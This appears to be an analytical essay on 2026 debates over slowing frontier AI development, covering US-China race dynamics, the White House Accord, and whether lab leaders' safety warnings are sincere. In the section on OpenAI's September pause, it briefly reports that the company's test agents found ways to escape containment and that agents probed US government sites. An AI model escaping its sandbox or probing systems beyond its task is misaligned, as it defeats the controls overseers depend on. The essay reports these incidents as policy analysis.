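Amodei wants China to cooperate, but he also wants the United States to stay ahead. In his September essay, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted in Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling, China's remote use of foreign data centers and unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. According to CzechCrunch, he thinks China is more likely to accept an agreement if democracies have a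 larger lead.

The New Indian Express calls the essay a "Subversion document" because it assumes that China will race if America slows down. The column argues that in the Leuven model, Subversion ends when the state that is behind fears disaster more, not when it has fewer chips. The model's formulas support this, since doubling the capability gap from 0.2 to 0.4 makes Subversion more common. The weaker state then races against a pausing leader whenever the model's cost parameter is below 4.1. But the weaker state's chance of winning falls from 38% to 8%, and the chance of disaster falls from 5.7% to 1.1%. Export controls may therefore make China's racing less dangerous even if they give China no reason to stop.

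A country can also restrict exports to a rival while negotiating with it, as the United States did with technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the SALT talks. But SALT recognized the Soviet Union as roughly an equal, and an AI agreement that preserved America's lead would not do that for China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will never accept permanent second place. They want the United States to offer a mutual deal and to threaten to throttle trade if China refuses.

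How much the United States could slow down alone depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Chinese companies learn from American models, research and mistakes, which can help them keep up with the leader but not overtake it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn this way.

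If American companies went at half speed and China's own research continued at its present rate, that research would need 26 to 28 months to catch up, assuming it is really 13 to 14 months behind. The Americans would by then have gained 13 to 14 months for safety work, about the lower end of Amodei's "extra year or two". This is only a rough estimate, since China's research could also accelerate.

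Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that a year or two is far too little. Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than any American lead, and so requires China's participation. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and to resume slowly only if talks fail. In the Leuven model, such a signal could help two states in Trust, but in Subversion it would help the weaker state overtake the stronger one. Lifland and ChinaTalk could agree on the size of the lead and still disagree about acting without China, because the main question is how long alignment will take.

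### The American and Chinese replies

Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay, according to The New Indian Express, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in Ireland. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". In the Leuven model, these statements correspond to a winner's advantage of 1 and very little harm from losing control, the combination most likely to make both states race.

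A fairly simple answer to Trump's question is that a rule that may ruin a company if it binds that company alone may do it little harm if it also binds all its rivals. Both companies in the payoff table would welcome a law that made them slow down. This does not prove that the executives are sincere, since they would also welcome a law that kept out newcomers.

China's commerce ministry took the essay as a sign that the United States wants "technological hegemony", Stan reported. The ministry treated one executive's proposal as American policy, although Trump had just rejected slowing down. The state-run Global Times quoted Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, as saying that Amodei admits he will need China's cooperation but wants to hold China back with limits on chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source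 models. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi himself, but the criticism Stan describes came from the ministry, the newspaper and the researchers it quoted.

Xiang's objection is the most serious of these, because it would apply even if Amodei had no commercial interest. A Chinese official who read the essay would see that China would clearly have fewer chips, while the safety benefit was much less certain. A better offer might let China buy more chips as inspectors gained access to its data centers. That would reduce the American lead Amodei wants to protect, so he would have to decide how much of that lead to give up for an agreement.

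The governments have kept talking despite the rhetoric. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have met unofficially since 2019. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei praised this in November. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they limited missiles. It helped them manage a crisis but did not slow the arms race.

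### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Nadella and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

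IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to keep them from hacking into other systems. It sets up an internal team to check that these controls work and hires an outside auditor or evaluator to check them too. An independent committee of its board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. The companies will meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the accord leaves open whether the commitments could become law.

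The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The White House announced deadlines on 3 December, Reuters reported. The six companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore be in place a month before they have common standards to apply.

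None of these commitments limits speed. A company could double its pace of development and still comply if it had the required teams and reports. If an auditor found a fault that would take months to fix, the accord wouldn't oblige the company to stop training in the meantime. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." When Trump signed the accord, he repeated that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and said there would probably be no second place.

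The accord would also do little to change the choices in the payoff table. Auditors report to each company's own board, so a rival may never learn what they found, and a company that breaks its promise faces no stated penalty. The regular meetings could become a place to negotiate limits on the pace of development, but even with the president's signature, a voluntary accord can't suspend the Sherman Act.

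## Warning of a danger while building it

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, a stronger version of its most powerful public model, on 9 November 2026, eight weeks after Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Critics have asked how anyone can warn of a catastrophe and keep building what might cause it.

### The charge as an argument

The charge has three premises and a conclusion.

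1. Anyone who believes that a product may cause a catastrophe should stop making it.
2. The heads of leading AI companies say they believe this about their own product.
3. They go on making it.
4. So either they don't mean what they say, or they are acting irresponsibly.

Even if the argument is sound, its conclusion is about the executives, not AI. A doctor who smokes can still be right that cigarettes are harmful. The July attack and AISI's tests are evidence of danger whether or not Amodei is sincere.

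The third premise is true, apart from some temporary pauses. The second leaves out a condition. Amodei thinks the risk of disaster depends on how companies build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. In November he rejected the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. OpenAI's leaders took a similar position the same day, writing that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

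Both companies therefore say that AI may cause a catastrophe if people build it badly, and that they themselves can build it well. Someone who believes this can keep building AI without contradicting themselves. But the belief is convenient for a company, and thezvi found no explanation in Amodei's essay of why he holds it or how he would discover that he was wrong. His promise to stop if he is wrong depends on his being able to find that out.

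Anthropic has also changed its promises before. In 2023 it sorted models into AI Safety Levels and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. When it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025, it had defined thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed warning signs it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and had been revised in 2024. A promise to stop is less reliable if the company can change the conditions before it meets them, though there can be good reasons to revise a safety policy.

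The first premise is too strong, because laboratories that study dangerous viruses could start an epidemic, and few people want to close them all. A more defensible version is that people should stop making such a product unless continuing makes the catastrophe less likely or brings benefits that justify the risk. Benefits alone are a weak excuse here, because most of the people at risk never agreed to take it. An airline passenger accepts a small chance of a crash in return for the trip, but nobody asked the public about superintelligence. So the companies' defense depends mainly on showing that the world is safer with them in the race.

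### What happens if one company stops

The usual reply is that a company that stops alone only lets others take the lead. Anthropic said in June that it would favor a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful companies are not at "a competitive disadvantage", according to a post quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

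Suppose three companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first. Two are careless, and each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. The third is careful and has a 6% chance. With all three in the race, the overall risk is about 8.7%. If the careful company leaves, the risk rises to 10%, even though that company can no longer cause the catastrophe itself.

But the careful company's presence also affects the other two. If they hurry to keep up with it and their risk rises to 12%, the overall risk is 10%, the same as without the careful company. If they hurry more than that, the careful company should leave. If they copy its safety practices instead and their risk falls to 9%, the overall risk falls to 8%.

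Amodei is counting on the second effect, which he calls a race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. But he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". thezvi objects that Anthropic gets others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that its idea of good safety is still woefully inadequate. By Amodei's own account, the race to the top also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading, which undermines the case for Anthropic to stay in front.

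Nobody has measured either effect, though there were examples of both that autumn. On the day Amodei promised to admit evaluators, Altman did too. Two months later, the companies were competing on price and performance. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September. Claude Fable 5.2 then beat it on some programming tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat it on an independent index of overall ability, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Eight days after Fable 5.2 came out, OpenAI released a better Astra and charged 20% less for it. OpenAI must have started work on that model well before then, so Anthropic's release can't be the reason it exists, but it may have affected the release date and the price.

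The reply also supports staying in the race, but not any particular speed. A company with a lead can give up some of it and still be ahead. In August, OpenAI slowed part of its work without waiting for an agreement. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. Meta was speeding up at the time, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, so the worry about rivals was real, but OpenAI slowed down anyway.

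### Three explanations for the warnings

One explanation is that the executives are sincerely worried but competition limits what they do about it. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the July statement, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because they would find it disturbing if the signers meant it, though this doesn't answer the critics' arguments. O'Callahan knows some of the people involved, which most critics don't. But he vouches for fellow signers, not for the companies' policies, and employees may be sincere while their employer does what its investors want.

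Dave Karpf, one of those critics, accepts that Amodei is sincere but does not say the same of Altman or Musk. Karpf argues that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions" because he is "not worried enough to delay going public". He expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. If he is right, Anthropic is likely to make sacrifices for safety only when they leave its competitive position intact. If Amodei's concern is stronger than Karpf thinks, the company is likely to let a rival get ahead sometimes.

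A second explanation is publicity. A warning that AI agents might take over the internet also advertises how powerful they are. In the same week in June that it filed paperwork for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September, according to Karpf, it was talking of a total market worth $30 trillion. If this explanation is right, the warnings should be loudest before shares go on sale and fade afterward, and the safety measures should require little sacrifice.

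Amodei's September essay was risky as advertising. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported speculation that the bankers might lower Anthropic's valuation or postpone the listing. Several major AI stocks fell by 4% to 8%, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). Outlook India found no evidence that Amodei had timed the essay for the listing. Another commercial reason to talk about danger is that a company that discloses its risks to investors is harder to sue for securities fraud if disaster strikes. But this explains a list of risks in a prospectus better than it explains a public appeal to slow down.

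Altman said on the day of the essay that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027, so the delay was less of a sacrifice than it appears. The company was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, pointed out that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription while Altman was discussing a slowdown with his staff. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by training more slowly if it can use the freed computers to serve them.

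The third explanation is that large companies want regulation that shuts out smaller rivals. The American Conservative makes the fullest case. It argues that newcomers couldn't afford to comply, and suspects that the real targets are open-source models, which sell for much less. It also thinks pacing would let loss-making companies cut their spending without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. It compares Amodei's plan to one that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed during the Great Depression, which called for government-backed trade associations to keep prices high. Swope's plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees and influenced the National Recovery Administration, which let industries write their own codes of competition. Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, wrote that "preserving a company's commercial advantage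 is not a safety objective." He supports independent evaluation but opposes limits that the leading AI companies negotiate among themselves.

A company with this motive should ask for laws that burden newcomers more than itself, seek protection from lawsuits and from stricter state laws, and avoid limits that bind only itself. Amodei's proposals fit this only in part. He wants to restrict chip sales to China, home of the strongest open-weight competitors. But his rules for American companies would apply only at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to shield a company from liability for harm. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. thezvi, who criticizes much else in the essay, strongly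 agrees with Amodei on both.

The third explanation fits OpenAI differently. OpenAI's Dean Ball said that open models such as China's Kimi K3 could undermine the leading companies' business model, according to Inc. Russia. This threat gives OpenAI a motive to restrict them. But in July, OpenAI opposed direct government regulation of models and wanted independent industry bodies to check them instead. Altman said that some people might be using real risks, knowingly or not, to argue for concentrating control of AI in a few companies. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called pacing "a ninja move" but warned that it might help open-source AI by raising regulated companies' costs.

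### What the companies did

The table lists the main steps that OpenAI and Anthropic took between July and the end of November 2026.

| Date | Slowing down | Going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI pauses training of one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack | |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows development of Astra | |
| August | Anthropic pauses some hacking tests and high-risk training environments | |
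| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause and a hold on its largest planned run | |
| Early September | | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| About 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its frontier models | |
| Late September or October | OpenAI abandons the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | |
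| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | | Anthropic seeks a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, with nearly $900 billion in future liabilities |
| 17 November | | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a 14-day wait, a training delay of at least six weeks and a pause in general releases | |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported OpenAI's August slowdown. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company wrote that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. During a later security effort, it also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects,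 according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. These measures took substantial resources, but GPT-6 Astra still came out about a month after the slowdown began.

The September pause followed more incidents. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dated the decision to 25 September. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after its own test agents had found ways to escape and its engineers had closed them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI later said the pause lasted 11 days, which puts its start at about 20 September. The Tribune article doesn't say whether the largest run, on hold since August, went ahead. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems appear.

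OpenAI's biggest sacrifice may have been abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems while its rivals were catching up. It did so less than two months before GPT-6.2 came out, according to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 was the company's first public model to be rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, and "critical" for hacking, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests before selling the model. This is consistent with its promise to require strong safeguards at the critical level, but OpenAI decided for itself that the safeguards were strong enough.

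Anthropic's August pause was less extensive, and it resumed most of the work after improving monitoring and isolation, according to Report's *Axios* (2026). The September essay had changed little about what Anthropic sold, as its November models show. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes a test in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a working prototype of an operating system. This is a constructive use of the coordination that Amodei fears in a swarm. However, Anthropic has Fable 5.2 pass risky questions about hacking and biology to an older model, and it allows only approved organizations to use Mythos 5.2, which lacks some of these restrictions.

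On 30 November, Anthropic announced its most demanding measures. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to alignment and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads, Parekh reports. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* adds that the training delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic will resume general releases of new frontier models once it has better filters against misuse. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. When he announced them, Fable 5.2 was three weeks old and led the independent index with 65 points, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. A pause in releases does much less harm to a company in that position than to one that has fallen behind.

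Spending plans showed no sign of a slowdown. In *Just say no to Anthropic’s IPO*, Marcus (2026) quotes an amended share filing in which Anthropic expects its costs to rise and its losses to continue. This counts against the idea that pacing saves money. If most of the nearly $900 billion in liabilities is for computing power, Anthropic will owe it even if it trains more slowly. Hock Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Broadcom, said the debate had not changed his long-term expectations for AI chips "in the least".

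### How long the delays are

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about 10 or 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released its 5.1 models in September, according to Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı*, so its 5.2 models came between six and ten weeks later. The table compares each delay with a ten-week gap.

| Measure | Length | Share of a ten-week gap between releases |
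|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | 14 days | 20% |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 16% |
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps build the next | 14 days | 20% |
| The same wait as Amodei proposes it for law | 60 to 90 days | 86% to 129% |
| Anthropic's delay to its next training run | at least 42 days | at least 60% |

These percentages make the measures look stronger than they are. During the 14-day wait, Anthropic's researchers can still use the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they lose only about 2.3 days of progress, or 3% of a ten-week gap. If it would double their speed, they lose seven days. The investor Gene Munster's September prediction was close to the first case: he expected the companies to slow from "200 mph" to 195, a 2.5% drop.

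By the same calculation, a 60-to-90-day wait sets research back 10 to 15 days if the new model makes research 20% faster, and 30 to 45 days if it doubles the speed of research. Global News attributes Anthropic's choice of the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. That pressure is a good excuse only if new models speed up research a great deal, which is also when the longer wait would do the most good. If they speed it up only a little, Anthropic could wait the 60 days that Amodei recommends for everyone and lose little time.

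The six-week delay is longer, but it applies to pretraining, and a company can release several improved versions between pretraining runs. Six weeks is about 12% of the interval between major runs if Anthropic starts one every year, and about 23% if it starts one every six months. Either way, it is a one-time delay. Amodei points out that six weeks matters in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

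OpenAI's own measure of progress shows no slowdown over the year as a whole. It tracks perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. According to 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), perplexity fell by less than 0.10 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and the end of 2025. It then fell by at least another 0.16 in under a year, to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for a model that OpenAI has not released. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026) points out that the numbers come from OpenAI's internal code, and that outsiders can't verify them or compare them reliably with other companies' figures. Progress might have been faster without the pauses, but the companies' customers and competitors saw stronger models arrive every two or three months, both before and after the call to slow down.

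### Which explanation fits the record

The weakest explanation for the warnings is that Anthropic wanted publicity before its listing. It went public around 20 November and announced its costliest measures ten days later. If it had only wanted publicity for the listing, it should have lost interest by then. Its shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before the announcement, and they rose about 10% on the day it was made. A critic could say that warnings still help to sell the company, but one day's trading doesn't show why investors bought.

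The desire to shut out rivals explains some of what the companies ask governments to do, especially about China, but little of what they did themselves. Abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra and moving capability researchers to security work put no burden on smaller companies. A desire to shut out rivals can also coexist with sincere concern about safety. Someone who sincerely thinks only careful companies should build AI will probably consider their own company careful, and will favor rules that keep careless ones out.

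The best explanation is that the companies' concern is sincere but gives way to competition, and Karpf's version of this explanation fits better than O'Callahan's. Both companies made real sacrifices for safety. OpenAI mostly did so after something had gone wrong, when almost any company would have stopped to make repairs. Anthropic says no incident prompted its November delay, which makes the delay better evidence of caution, though outsiders can't confirm the original schedule. Neither company's pauses interrupted its steady releases for long. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had a "real competitive cost", but OpenAI was selling a stronger model within seven weeks of restarting.

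The record therefore gives little support to the charge that the companies are insincere. Whether they are irresponsible depends on how dangerous the next models are. If the chance of catastrophe is as low as Amodei thinks it can be, a few weeks of extra security work may be reasonable. If it is close to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, a wait that sets research back by two or three days is far too short, even for a company that expects its rivals to carry on.

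Anthropic's delayed training run should provide a better test in January, when the company decides whether to extend the delay. Anthropic would give up little by extending the delay if it still had the best public model. If OpenAI or Google had overtaken the company, a further delay would be the kind of sacrifice that Karpf doesn't expect Amodei to make.
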